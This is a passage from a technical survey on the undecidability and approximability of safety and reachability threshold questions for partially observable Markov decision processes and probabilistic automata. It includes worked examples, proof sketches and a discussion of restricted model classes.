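This ratio is 1 if $i = j$ and grows quickly with the difference between $i$ and $j$. The automaton also tracks $i - j$ modulo 12, so it detects any difference that is not a multiple of 12. If the difference is a nonzero multiple of 12, it is at least 12, so "different" is at least $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ times as likely as "same".

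A record contains many such comparisons. The automaton counts the record as correct if every comparison gives "same" and as incorrect if every comparison gives "different". Otherwise it gives no verdict. The two verdicts are equally likely if the record is true, but "incorrect" is at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct" if the record is false.

Verdicts are extremely rare, so the input word must repeat the record many times. The automaton accepts at the first "correct" verdict and rejects if ten "incorrect" verdicts come before it. With enough copies of a true record, it rejects with probability only slightly above $2^{-10}$. If the machine never halts, every record is false, and the automaton accepts with probability at most about 0.005.

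Rote estimates that a run of $m$ steps needs about $5 \cdot 4^{m^2}$ copies of its record, or about $8 \times 10^{60}$ for ten steps. He also shows that the problem stays undecidable even if all transition probabilities are 0, 1/2 or 1 and the automaton has only two letters.

### From words to safety

A PFA reads a finite word and then stops, but a safety objective covers an infinite run. The following construction connects the two. It derives the result for safety from the emptiness result and is shorter than the published proof.

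Take a PFA and a threshold $\lambda$ strictly between zero and one. The POMDP has the states of the PFA and two absorbing states, one safe and one unsafe. Every state produces the same observation. The agent can take these actions:

- A letter ends the run with probability 1/2. In that case, the process moves to the safe absorbing state with probability $\lambda$ and to the unsafe one with probability $1 - \lambda$. With the remaining probability of 1/2, the PFA reads the letter and moves as usual.
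- Stop ends the run at once. It leads to the safe absorbing state if the PFA is in an accepting state, and to the unsafe one otherwise.

Suppose the agent plays the letters of a word $w$ and then stops. With probability $2^{-|w|}$, the run survives all the letters, and stopping is then safe with probability $P(w)$. If the run ends earlier, it ends safely with probability $\lambda$. The probability of staying safe is therefore

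$$\bigl(1 - 2^{-|w|}\bigr)\lambda + 2^{-|w|} P(w) = \lambda + 2^{-|w|}\bigl(P(w) - \lambda\bigr),$$

which is above $\lambda$ exactly when $P(w)$ is. If the agent never stops, the run ends at random sooner or later with probability one, and the agent stays safe with probability exactly $\lambda$. So some policy has a safety probability above $\lambda$ exactly when some word has an acceptance probability above $\lambda$, and an algorithm for the threshold question would decide PFA emptiness.

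The random endings are needed because a safety objective doesn't require the agent to ever stop. Without them, the agent could reach the unsafe state only by stopping at the wrong time, so it could stay safe by playing letters forever, and the safety value would be one for every PFA. With them, playing letters forever is safe with probability exactly $\lambda$, so the agent can exceed $\lambda$ only by stopping after a word that the PFA accepts with probability greater than $\lambda$.

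Randomising does not help the agent. A deterministic policy here is either a finite word followed by stop or an infinite sequence of letters. As before, a randomised policy is equivalent to choosing one of these at random, so its safety probability is an average of theirs and can exceed $\lambda$ only if at least one of theirs does.

For the pairs $a = (1, 12)$ and $b = (21, 1)$ with $\lambda = 1/8$, the best policy is to play $a$, then $b$, then stop. The run survives both letters with probability 1/4, so the safety value is

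$$\frac18 + \frac14 \cdot \frac{1}{52{,}488} = \frac18 + \frac{1}{209{,}952} \approx 0.1250048.$$

For a list of pairs without a solution, the safety value is exactly 0.125. Both values round to 0.12500 at five decimal places. More decimal places would separate them, but no fixed number of places is enough for every list, because the shortest solution can be very long and each additional letter shrinks the advantage.

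The wide margin in Condon and Lipton's proof disappears here for the same reason. A word with $P(w) = 0.99$ improves on $\lambda$ by less than $2^{-|w|}$. For reachability, the agent has to stop to reach the target, so the construction needs no random endings and keeps the margin. This is why approximation is harder for reachability than for safety.

Whatever the agent does, the run in this POMDP ends within 20 letters with probability above 0.999999. The threshold question is therefore undecidable even when runs are almost always short. Because the run ends with probability one, the probability of staying safe equals the probability of reaching the safe absorbing state. The threshold question for reachability is thus undecidable too.

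Chatterjee and colleagues published a proof in 2011 that the threshold question for safety is undecidable for every rational $\lambda$ strictly between zero and one, again without informative observations. They build the random endings into the two-state automata themselves, where every letter leads to an unsafe absorbing state with probability 1/2. As printed, their proof allows the digit 0, omits a factor of 1/4 in front of the squared difference and does not exclude the empty word. The construction above avoids these errors, and the theorem still holds. They also prove that no algorithm can decide whether some word has a safety probability of exactly $\lambda$.

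### A single automaton is enough

The emptiness problem can be undecidable even for a fixed automaton, when only the starting distribution varies. An engineer usually has one robot or machine to certify, but even years of studying its transition probabilities may not yield an algorithm that works for every starting distribution.

Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, constructs a probabilistic finite automaton with seven states, one of them accepting, and a threshold of 1/7. The automaton has six letters according to the theorem and its proof, but five according to the abstract. The proof starts from a list of seven pairs of strings by Yuri Matiyasevich and Géraud Sénizergues, for which the Post correspondence problem is undecidable even if all the strings except one are fixed. That string belongs to a pair that every solution uses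 at the start and nowhere else. Rote encodes this pair in the starting distribution and turns the other six into the letters.

Combined with the construction for safety, this gives a fixed POMDP with nine states and seven actions. No algorithm can decide, for every initial belief, whether the safety value of this POMDP is above 1/7. The inputs differ only in the initial probabilities of the seven states.

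All the transition probabilities of Rote's automaton are positive because he gives each transition matrix a weight of only 0.01 and adds a completely random move with weight 0.99. With each letter, the random move makes the difference between the acceptance probability and 1/7 a hundred times smaller. It never changes whether the probability is above or below 1/7, and the emptiness problem depends only on that.

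Since every transition is possible, the belief support carries no information. If the agent can see when the run has ended, the support consists of the same seven states until then, whatever letters the agent plays. For this POMDP, the answer to the almost-sure question is always no, because every action can lead to the unsafe state, and the answer to the positive question is always yes, because every letter can end the run safely. The deletion procedure settles both questions at once, but the threshold question depends entirely on probabilities that the procedure does not use.

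### "Above" and "at least"

All the safety results so far concern a probability strictly above $\lambda$. A safety requirement is more likely to be a probability of at least some threshold, such as 99.9 percent, and the proof does not cover that case. In the POMDP built from a PFA, an agent that never stops is safe with probability exactly $\lambda$, so the answer to whether an agent can be safe with probability at least $\lambda$ is always yes.

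For finite words, Rote's theorem holds for both versions, because no word gives his seven-state automaton an acceptance probability of exactly 1/7. For safety, the two versions differ in which answers a search can confirm.

The first case is "at least $\lambda$". For any number of steps $n$, an algorithm can compute the highest probability of staying safe for $n$ steps, because there are only finitely many deterministic $n$-step policies to try. If this probability is below $\lambda$ for some $n$, the answer is no.

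If the answer is no, then for some $n$ no $n$-step policy is safe with probability at least $\lambda$. To see why, suppose instead that for every $n$ some $n$-step policy is safe with probability at least $\lambda$. Cutting such a policy short leaves a policy that is also safe with probability at least $\lambda$, and each policy has only finitely many one-step extensions. By König's lemma, which says that an infinite tree with finite branching has an infinite branch, there is an infinite policy whose first $n$ steps are safe with probability at least $\lambda$ for every $n$. This policy stays safe forever with probability at least $\lambda$, so the answer is yes.

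The same argument, with the safety value in place of $\lambda$, shows that there is always a policy that attains the safety value. The two readings of "at least $\lambda$" distinguished earlier therefore agree for safety, although they can differ for reachability.

It also follows that no version of the construction could turn solvable lists of pairs, and only those, into POMDPs with a safety value of at least $\lambda$. If a list has a solution, we can find it by trying all sequences in order of length. If it had none, the search over $n$ would eventually confirm that the safety value is below $\lambda$. Running both searches side by side would therefore decide the correspondence problem, which no algorithm can do. A proof that the "at least $\lambda$" question is undecidable has to make a solution or a halting program correspond to the answer no.

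Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan, in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of Randomization in Finite State Monitors*, settle both versions for monitors, a closely related model. A monitor watches an endless stream of events from a running system and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Their monitors are finite automata with random transitions and an absorbing reject state that represents the alarm. If we treat the events as actions and the reject state as unsafe, a monitor is a POMDP with a safety objective and no informative observations.

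They show that it is undecidable whether a monitor lets any stream pass, both if the probability of no alarm has to be above a threshold and if it has to be at least the threshold. Their results also say how far a search can get:

| Does some stream pass with probability ... | A search can confirm every yes | A search can confirm every no |
|---|---|---|
| above $\lambda$? | yes | no |
| at least $\lambda$? | no | yes |

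Since monitors are a special case of POMDPs, the "at least" version of the threshold question is also undecidable for POMDPs. Replacing "above" with "at least" in a safety requirement therefore doesn't make it checkable in general. It only changes which systems can keep a search running forever. With "above", these are systems whose safety probability is at or below the threshold, and with "at least", those whose safety probability is at or above it.

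## Approximating the safety probability, and why reachability differs

No algorithm can always decide whether the safety value exceeds a threshold, but an algorithm can compute the safety value of any POMDP to within any positive error. Fijalkow and colleagues credit this result to Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues (2020), who prove it in *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs*. No such approximation algorithm exists for reachability.

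### Bounds from above and below

An algorithm can approximate the safety value if it can compute upper and lower bounds that get arbitrarily close to each other.

Let $u_n$ be the highest probability of staying safe for $n$ steps, which an algorithm can compute. This is an upper bound on the safety value, because no policy can stay safe forever with a higher probability. As $n$ grows, $u_n$ converges to the safety value, by the argument from König's lemma in the previous section.

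A lower bound requires a policy whose safety we can guarantee for the whole infinite run. Suppose the agent has followed some plan for $n$ steps and now has belief $b$. The support of $b$ may not be winning, but it may contain a smaller winning support $B'$ that holds most of the probability. As in the method for the positive question, the agent can then act as if the true state were in $B'$. Its probability of staying safe is at least $b(B')$, the total probability that $b$ gives to $B'$. Choosing the best plan and the best $B'$ gives the lower bound

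$$\ell_n = \max_{n\text{-step policies}} \; \sum_{h} \Pr(h)\, \max_{\substack{B' \subseteq \operatorname{supp}(b_h) \\ B' \text{ winning}}} b_h(B'),$$

where $h$ runs over the observable histories of length $n$, $b_h$ is the belief after $h$, and the inner maximum is zero if the support contains no winning support.

The earlier four-state example, with fair coin tosses and a safety value of 0.5, illustrates both bounds. State 2 is the hidden state that is safe forever.

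| Steps $n$ | Belief in state 2, if still safe | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.941 | 0.5 | 0.531 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.501 |

For the machine without inspection, starting with belief 0.9 for good and 0.1 for worn, the bounds meet after two steps. The lower bound is 0.9 from the start, because {good} is winning and has probability 0.9. The upper bound for one step is 0.95, the probability that running once is safe. For two steps it falls to 0.9, because finishing at once is safe with probability 0.9 and running twice with probability only 0.88.

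### Why the bounds always meet

The proof by Bertrand and colleagues builds on decisiveness, a property of infinite Markov chains that Parosh Abdulla, Noomene Ben Henda and Richard Mayr introduced in 2007. A chain is decisive if, with probability one, it reaches either a target or a state from which it can no longer reach the target. An algorithm can approximate the probability of reaching the target in a decisive chain by exploring the chain step by step until the paths that have done neither have only a small total probability.

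If we treat the beliefs of a POMDP as states and the unsafe state as the target, the resulting process need not be decisive. In the four-state example, a process in state 2 never fails. But the agent's belief always assigns some probability to state 1, so the process never reaches a belief from which failure is impossible.

Bertrand and colleagues solve this by also stopping at beliefs that are almost good enough. Let $\varepsilon$ be the permitted error. We call a belief nearly won if it gives probability at least $1 - \varepsilon/2$ to some winning support. We can assume that the agent sees when it enters an unsafe state, because by then it has already failed and the information cannot help it. The algorithm works as follows:

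1. Use the deletion procedure to find all winning supports.
2. Build the tree of beliefs that can arise within $n$ steps. End a branch when the agent fails or when the belief is nearly won, and call all other branches open.
3. Working backwards from the ends of the branches, compute two numbers. $L_n$ is the highest probability of reaching a nearly won belief, and $U_n$ is the highest probability of either reaching one or still being on an open branch after $n$ steps.
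4. Stop if $U_n - L_n$ is at most $\varepsilon/2$. Otherwise increase $n$ and return to step 2.

The safety value is at most $U_n$, because a run that stays safe either reaches a nearly won belief or is still on an open branch. It is at least $(1 - \varepsilon/2)\,L_n$, because an agent with a nearly won belief can stay safe with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon/2$. When the algorithm stops, the bounds differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

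The algorithm always stops because an agent on an open branch keeps running a risk. Take any open belief and set aside every state with probability below $\varepsilon/(2|S|)$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. Together these states have probability at most $\varepsilon/2$. The remaining states cannot form a winning support, since the belief would then be nearly won. The deletion rounds therefore give, for any deterministic policy, a path of fewer than $2^{|S|}$ steps from one of the remaining states to an unsafe state. If $p$ is again the smallest positive transition probability, the agent fails within $2^{|S|}$ steps with probability at least

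$$\beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{2|S|}\; p^{\,2^{|S|}}.$$

The same bound holds for randomised policies, which are mixtures of deterministic ones. So the probability of still being on an open branch after $k$ blocks of $2^{|S|}$ steps is at most $(1-\beta)^k$, which tends to zero. $U_n$ exceeds $L_n$ by at most this probability, so the difference eventually falls below $\varepsilon/2$.

The algorithm also produces a policy whose probability of staying safe is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The agent follows the best choices in the tree until it reaches a nearly won belief, then tracks a winning support. The policy needs only finite memory because the tree and the set of supports are finite.

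For four states, $p = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the argument guarantees only that the algorithm stops within about $7 \times 10^{20}$ steps, although the bounds for the machine met after two. The required depth can be doubly exponential in the number of states, and the tree can grow exponentially with its depth. Any approximation algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. In the restart construction described earlier, the safety value is one if the original POMDP has an almost-surely safe policy and zero otherwise. An approximation with an error below one half would therefore decide whether such a policy exists, which is an EXPTIME-complete problem.

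### What an approximation can settle

We can compare the safety value with a threshold $\lambda$ by running the algorithm with smaller and smaller errors, unless the two are equal, in which case the procedure runs forever. If the value is above $\lambda$, the lower bound eventually rises above $\lambda$, and if it is below $\lambda$, the upper bound eventually falls below $\lambda$.

The proof that the threshold question is undecidable depends entirely on this exceptional case, because the POMDP it constructs has a safety value above $\lambda$ if the list of pairs has a solution and exactly $\lambda$ if it has none.

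This value is easy to approximate. A word of more than 20 letters can improve on $\lambda$ by less than $2^{-21}$, because each letter ends the run with probability one half. By trying every word of up to 20 letters, an algorithm can therefore compute the safety value to within 0.0000005. For the pairs $a = (1, 12)$ and $b = (21, 1)$, trying words of up to two letters is enough to confirm that the value is above 1/8, because $ab$ is a solution. For a list without a solution, the algorithm's upper bounds approach 1/8 but never reach it, so it can never rule out a longer solution.

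An engineer can avoid the exceptional case by accepting a tolerance. Suppose the required safety probability is at least 0.999, and we run the algorithm with $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The algorithm always stops. If its final upper bound is below 0.999, no policy meets the requirement. Otherwise its lower bound is at least 0.998, and it has found a policy that is safe with at least that probability.

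For very safe systems, an absolute error of 0.001 may be too crude, because it cannot distinguish a risk of one in ten thousand from one in a million. An algorithm can also approximate the lowest possible probability of failure to within any chosen percentage. It first uses the deletion procedure to check whether this probability is zero. If it isn't, the algorithm reduces $\varepsilon$ until the error is small compared with this probability.

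Over infinite runs of a POMDP, an algorithm can approximate the probability of safety but not that of reachability. Bertrand and colleagues point out that none of the classic undecidability results for probabilistic automata rules out approximating the safety value.

Staying safe means never reaching an unsafe state, so the safety value is one minus the *lowest* probability of reaching an unsafe state. The reachability value is the *highest* probability of reaching a target. An algorithm can approximate the lowest probability of reaching a given state in every POMDP, but no algorithm can do this for the highest in every POMDP.

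### How large the error must be for reachability

No algorithm can always tell whether the reachability value of a POMDP is above 2/3 or below 1/3, even if we know that one of the two is true. Fijalkow and colleagues trace this result to Condon and Lipton's 1989 proof and to the 2003 paper by Madani, Hanks and Condon.

This result relies on the automata from the previous section that either accept some word with probability above 0.99 or accept every word with probability at most 0.01. If we add a stop action that leads to the target from accepting states and to a dead end from all others, the reachability value is the supremum of the acceptance probabilities over all words.

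Rote notes that the two probabilities can be brought as close to one and zero as we like. The automaton compares counter values modulo 12 and rejects after ten "incorrect" verdicts. Suppose, for example, that we change these numbers to 24 and 20. For a true record, the two verdicts remain equally likely, so 20 "incorrect" verdicts come before the first "correct" one with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. For a false record, "incorrect" is now at least $2^{23}$ times as likely as "correct", so the probability that a "correct" verdict comes before 20 "incorrect" ones is at most about $20/2^{23}$, or 2.4 in a million. The automaton needs more states, but still only finitely many.

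Therefore, no algorithm can approximate the reachability value of every POMDP with a guaranteed error below one half. If we made the margin wide enough, such an algorithm would distinguish the two cases by giving an estimate above 0.5 in one and below 0.5 in the other. We can guarantee an error of at most one half by answering 0.5 for every POMDP.

### Turning a small advantage into near-certainty

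The gap in these results comes from amplification, or repeating an experiment until a small difference in probability becomes large. A construction by Gimbert and Oualhadj shows this especially clearly, and also proves that limit-sure reachability is undecidable. They originally gave it for automata on finite words, and Chatterjee and colleagues adapted it to reachability in their 2011 paper.

The construction starts from a PFA, and we want to know whether it accepts any word with probability above 1/2. In a new POMDP, the agent can run this PFA as often as it likes by playing a start marker, then a word, then an end marker. We call each run a trial, which comes up heads if the PFA accepts the word and tails if it does not. The agent never sees the result. It can also play a separator, which ends the current block of trials and begins a new one.

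Before the first trial, a hidden fair coin toss selects one of two games:

- In the first game, the agent wins if at least one block consists entirely of heads.
- In the second game, the agent loses if at least one block consists entirely of tails, and wins otherwise.

When the agent stops, the process moves to the target if the agent has won its game and to a dead end otherwise. The agent doesn't know which game it is playing, so it needs a sequence of actions that does well in both.

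Suppose the agent always uses a word with acceptance probability $x$ and plays $K$ blocks of $m$ trials each. A block is all heads with probability $x^m$ and all tails with probability $(1-x)^m$. The probability of winning the first game is

$$1 - \left(1 - x^m\right)^K,$$

and the probability of losing the second game is

$$1 - \left(1 - (1-x)^m\right)^K.$$

If no word has an acceptance probability above 1/2, every block is at least as likely to be all tails as all heads, even if the agent uses different words within a block. The agent is therefore at least as likely to lose the second game as to win the first, and its overall probability of reaching the target is at most 1/2.

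If $x$ is above 1/2, longer blocks help the agent. An all-heads block is $(x/(1-x))^m$ times as likely as an all-tails block, and this ratio grows without limit as $m$ increases. The agent can choose $m$ and $K$ so that it almost certainly gets an all-heads block in the first game but very probably avoids an all-tails block in the second.

Take $x = 0.6$ and blocks of 15 trials. A block is all heads with probability about 0.00047 and all tails with probability about 0.0000011. Over 13,000 blocks, the agent wins the first game with probability about 0.998 and loses the second with probability about 0.014. It therefore reaches the target with probability about 0.992. The table shows the effect of the block length for $x = 0.6$:

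| Trials per block | Number of blocks | Wins first game | Loses second game | Reaches target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 0.998 | 0.561 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.100 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 13,000 | 0.998 | 0.014 | 0.992 |
| 20 | 170,000 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

With still longer blocks and more of them, the probability comes as close to one as we like. This works for any $x$ above 1/2, but it takes far more trials as $x$ gets closer to 1/2. For $x = 0.51$, the agent needs about $2 \times 10^{45}$ blocks of 152 trials to reach the target with probability 0.992.

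The reachability value of the new POMDP is therefore one if the PFA accepts some word with probability above 1/2, and at most 1/2 otherwise. An algorithm for limit-sure reachability would decide the PFA emptiness problem for the threshold 1/2, which is undecidable. Almost-sure reachability, however, is decidable. Belly and colleagues cite both results to show how much the almost-sure and limit-sure questions differ for reachability, although they coincide for safety.

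Amplification fails for safety because the agent cannot run for arbitrarily long. The construction for safety needs its random endings to make the agent stop. The example with $x = 0.6$ needs 195,000 trials, and with random endings a run would last through that many with probability below $2^{-195{,}000}$.

### The missing upper bound

For reachability, the lower bounds are easy to compute. An algorithm can find the highest probability of reaching the target within $n$ steps, and this rises to the reachability value as $n$ grows. If the value is above $\lambda$, a search over increasing $n$ will therefore confirm it.

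We still need a sequence of upper bounds that falls to the reachability value. The obvious candidate can stay well above it. The $n$th bound in this sequence is the highest probability that, after $n$ steps, the agent has either reached the target or could still reach it. Bertrand and colleagues show that these bounds converge to the highest probability of either reaching the target or remaining forever at beliefs from which the agent could still reach it. This limit can exceed the reachability value because an agent that could always reach the target may never do so.

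For example, suppose the machine without inspection also has a "wait" action that changes nothing, and the agent starts with belief 0.9 for good and 0.1 for worn. The agent's highest probability of reaching done is still 0.9. But it could still finish the job after waiting $n$ steps, so the upper bound is 1 for every $n$.

This case is easy to fix. Waiting leads back to the same belief, so an algorithm can merge the two copies and detect the loop. Bertrand and colleagues have a second method that does this, and it always converges if only finitely many beliefs can arise. In general, however, an agent can keep reaching new beliefs forever without losing its chance of success, as it does in Gimbert and Oualhadj's construction while it plays more and more trials. No algorithm can compute upper bounds that converge to the reachability value for every POMDP. If one could, it could combine them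 with the lower bounds to approximate the value, which Condon and Lipton's result rules out.

For safety, an agent that remains undecided fails with probability at least $\beta$ in each block of $2^{|S|}$ steps, so the total probability of the open branches eventually falls close to zero. This argument doesn't carry over to reachability, where remaining undecided may carry no risk.

Reach-avoid objectives have the same problem, because they become reachability objectives once we make the unsafe states absorbing. Suppose a solver has found a policy that completes a job safely with probability 0.6. It can prove that the policy achieves this, but no solver can determine for every POMDP whether a better policy would achieve 0.99.

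## Restrictions that make threshold questions answerable

A threshold question can become answerable if we set a deadline, limit the policy's memory or restrict the class of models. Alternatively, we can keep the question unchanged and accept a tool that sometimes gives no answer.

### Setting a deadline

If only the first $n$ steps count, an algorithm can compute the value of any POMDP exactly. The method is backward induction over beliefs. For reach-avoid, let $V_n(b)$ be the highest probability of reaching the target within $n$ steps from belief $b$. Then $V_0(b)$ is the probability that $b$ gives to the target, and

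$$V_n(b) = \max_a \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b, a)\; V_{n-1}(b_{a,o}).$$

For the machine with noisy inspection, let $g$ be the probability that it is good and $1-g$ the probability that it is worn. With one step left, the agent can only finish, so $V_1 = g$. With two steps left, it can also service and then finish, so $V_2 = \max(g, 1-g)$.

If the agent inspects when $g = 0.9$ and three steps are left, it sees "looks good" with probability 0.78, which raises $g$ to 0.981, and "looks worn" with probability 0.22, which lowers $g$ to 0.614. Finishing is still the best choice after either reading, so inspecting gains nothing and $V_3 = 0.9$.

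With four steps left, the agent has time for a second inspection after "looks worn". It finishes if the second reading is "looks good" and services if it is "looks worn" again. This succeeds with probability 0.85 instead of 0.614, so

$$V_4 = 0.78 \times 0.981 + 0.22 \times 0.85 \approx 0.952.$$

The agent can therefore finish the job safely with probability above 0.95 within four steps, but not within three.

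With four actions and two observations, the tree of beliefs has $8^{20}$ branches after 20 steps, about $10^{18}$. But an algorithm can explore the tree one branch at a time, storing only the current one, so it needs polynomial memory if the horizon is no longer than the model's description. The threshold question for such horizons is PSPACE-complete.

The lower bound follows from the tape construction used earlier for EXPTIME-hardness. Alternating polynomial-time machines solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. Suppose such a machine has $m$ tape cells, runs for $T$ steps and has two options at each universal choice. If it rejects its input, every policy in the corresponding POMDP fails before the deadline with probability at least $2^{-T}/m$, whereas if it accepts, some policy never fails. A threshold of $1 - 2^{-T}/m$ separates the two cases and can be written in polynomially many bits.

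A guarantee for a fixed number of steps also holds for the infinite run when the objective is reachability, but not when it is safety. A policy that reaches the target within four steps with probability 0.952 also reaches it eventually with at least that probability, whereas a policy that is safe for four steps may still be certain to fail later.

Planning only a few steps ahead can lead to certain failure, as in the machine without inspection. Suppose the agent's belief is 0.8 for good and 0.2 for worn. A run breaks the machine with probability 0.1, and if the machine survives, Bayes' rule gives the same belief again. Finishing at once is safe with probability 0.8, while running twice is safe for two steps with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$. An agent that plans two steps ahead therefore runs the machine, and because its belief stays the same, it makes the same choice at every step. Its guarantee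 of 0.81 for the next two steps is always correct, but it eventually breaks the machine with probability one. Planning three steps ahead would be enough here, because $0.9^3 = 0.729$ is less than 0.8, but other models need a much longer horizon.

Discounting acts like a soft deadline and can cause the same mistake. If a failure after $t$ earlier steps counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one, running forever has a discounted risk of $0.1/(1 - 0.9\gamma)$ and finishing has a risk of 0.2. An agent with $\gamma$ below $5/9$ therefore runs the machine until it breaks. An algorithm can approximate discounted values to any precision, because late rewards hardly count, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a discounted value exceeds a threshold.

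### Fixing the amount of memory

Restricting the agent to finite-memory policies doesn't by itself make threshold questions decidable. Chatterjee and colleagues point out in their 2013 paper that the undecidability proofs use finite words, and a finite-memory policy can play any finite word.

For safety, restricting the agent to finite-memory policies doesn't change the answer. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, state that if any policy stays safe with probability above $\lambda$, some finite-memory policy does too. Their proof assumes that, almost surely, a run that stays safe reaches a winning support. This is false for the earlier four-state example, where half of all runs stay safe although the support remains {1, 2} forever. The theorem is still true, because the approximation algorithm for safety produces finite-memory policies whose safety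 probability is as close to the safety value as we like. The same holds for reachability because, as Fijalkow and colleagues note, the agent can copy a good policy for enough steps and then act arbitrarily.

The question becomes decidable if we also fix the number $k$ of memory states. The policy is then a finite-state controller that randomly selects an action and then its next memory state, based on its current memory state and observation. Only the probabilities of these choices are unknown.

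*Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) turns this search into a question about a parametric Markov chain, whose transition probabilities are polynomials in unknown parameters. The chain has one state for each pair of a POMDP state and a memory state. Suppose the controller takes an action with probability $p$, the action leads to state $s'$ with probability 0.6, and the controller then moves to memory state 1 with probability $q$. This contributes $0.6\,p\,q$ to the probability of moving to the pair $(s', 1)$. Pairs with the same observation and memory state share parameters, so the controller can't use information it doesn't observe. The valid parameter choices give exactly the controllers with $k$ memory states. The number of parameters is at most proportional to $|O| \cdot |A| \cdot k^2$.

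The machine with noisy inspection needs only one parameter to show how this works. Consider a policy that remembers nothing except the last reading, which we store in the observation. It inspects if there is no reading, and finishes after "looks good". After "looks worn", it services with probability $p$ and otherwise inspects again. After a successful service there is no current reading, so it inspects again. Let $x$ be the probability of success if the machine is good and the agent is about to inspect, and $y$ the same probability for a worn machine. Then

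$$x = 0.85 + 0.15(1-p)\,x, \qquad y = 0.85\bigl(p\,x + (1-p)\,y\bigr).$$

With the usual initial belief, the threshold question for these policies is whether some $p$ between 0 and 1 gives $0.9x + 0.1y > \lambda$.

| $p$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.900 | 0.914 | 0.922 | 0.895 | 0.837 |

So the answer is yes for a threshold of 0.92. No deterministic policy based only on the last reading gets above 0.9. Randomising helps because the agent usually asks for another reading before it risks a service, which partly makes up for not being able to count readings.

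In general, the result is a list of polynomial equations and inequalities, and the question is whether any real numbers satisfy them all. This problem is decidable in polynomial space. If the controller can never reach the target from some state, the equations alone may not determine the probability of reaching it from there, so the algorithm has to set that probability to zero. Which states these are depends on which parameters are zero, so the algorithm considers each pattern of zeros separately.

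Even for policies with no memory, the problem is NP-hard. It is also at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a given number, a problem not known to be in NP. For deterministic controllers of a fixed size, the problem is NP-complete, a known result restated in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025). An algorithm can guess the controller and check it by solving linear equations. But there are soon too many controllers to try them all. With three observations and four actions, there are 262,144 deterministic controllers with two memory states and about $3 \times 10^{19}$ with five, if the next memory state depends only on the current one and the observation.

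We can apply this restriction to any POMDP, but a "no" answer means only that no controller of the chosen size meets the threshold. The best policy in the table succeeds with probability 0.922, while a controller that counts readings can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

### Restricting the model

Some classes of POMDPs avoid the undecidability results because they restrict how information about the hidden state can be gained or lost. If a model already belongs to such a class, the user loses nothing by accepting the restriction, so this is worth checking first.

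In a deterministic POMDP, the current state and the action determine the next state and the observation, so the only uncertainty is about the initial state. After any history, each possible initial state has either been ruled out or led to exactly one current state. Therefore, with $n$ states, at most $(n+1)^n$ beliefs can arise. An algorithm can build the finite MDP of these beliefs, compute its value exactly, and so answer every threshold question.

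A quasi-deterministic POMDP still has deterministic transitions, but its observations may be random, which can produce infinitely many beliefs. The same can happen in the multiple-environment models described earlier, where the hidden environment never changes. An example is a deck with one card missing, from which the agent repeatedly draws a card and puts it back until it is ready to guess the missing one. In many papers on these models, the goal is a policy that works in every environment. If each environment is given a prior probability, the model is an ordinary POMDP.

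Fijalkow and colleagues introduced a class that contains all of these. A POMDP is posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. That is, for every $s$, $a$ and $o$, at most one $s'$ has $T(o, s' \mid s, a) > 0$. The belief support therefore never grows in size, and an agent that learns the current state knows the state from then on.

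All three versions of the machine fail this test because running a good machine can leave it good or make it worn, and the agent sees "still works" either way. If we remove the run action, the version with noisy inspection is quasi-deterministic and the other two are deterministic. If we instead keep the run action and add a signal that sounds exactly when a good machine becomes worn, the machine is posterior-deterministic, although its transitions are still random.

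For posterior-deterministic POMDPs, the reachability value can be approximated to any precision. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$, an algorithm can distinguish a value of at least $\lambda + \varepsilon$ from one below $\lambda$ in triply exponential time. The algorithm explores the tree of beliefs, but a plain search would run into the problem from the previous section, where the agent can delay forever without losing its chance of success. Fijalkow and colleagues add three rules to deal with this:

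- **Split.** Suppose the agent can stay within a group of supports for as long as it likes, and the observations there have different probabilities for different hidden states. The agent can then become almost certain which of the distinguishable cases holds. The algorithm replaces the belief by these cases and adds up their values.
- **Exit.** If the observations in such a group don't distinguish the hidden states, staying longer only moves the same probabilities between states. Only finitely many beliefs can arise there, so the algorithm compares all the ways of leaving the group.
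- **Cut.** If a state's probability becomes very small, the algorithm removes the state from the belief and accepts a small error.

On the machine without the run action, noisy inspection allows a split because the agent can inspect until it is almost certain of the machine's condition. The value is therefore $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1$. If the earlier wait action replaces inspection, the algorithm uses an exit, and the best exit is to finish, which gives a value of 0.9. The cut handles cases like the later steps of the four-state example, where state 1 remains possible but its probability keeps falling.

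Each split or cut makes the support smaller, and supports never grow in this class, so any branch contains fewer than $n$ splits and cuts in total. In a general POMDP, a state that the algorithm has removed could become possible again at the next step, and the errors could add up without limit.

In a revealing POMDP, the agent can lose track of the state, but only temporarily. Belly and colleagues define two versions. A POMDP is weakly revealing if, under every policy, the agent almost surely knows the exact state infinitely often. It is strongly revealing if every transition has a positive probability of producing a signal that identifies the new state.

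Strong revelation is easy to check from the transition table. Testing weak revelation requires deciding whether, under some policy, there is a positive probability that the state is never known after some point. This is a positive coBüchi question about a model that records the support together with the state, so it is decidable. Belly and colleagues construct a weakly revealing POMDP with $n+2$ states in which no revelation can occur in fewer than $2^n - 1$ steps, so the wait for a revelation can be exponential in the number of states.

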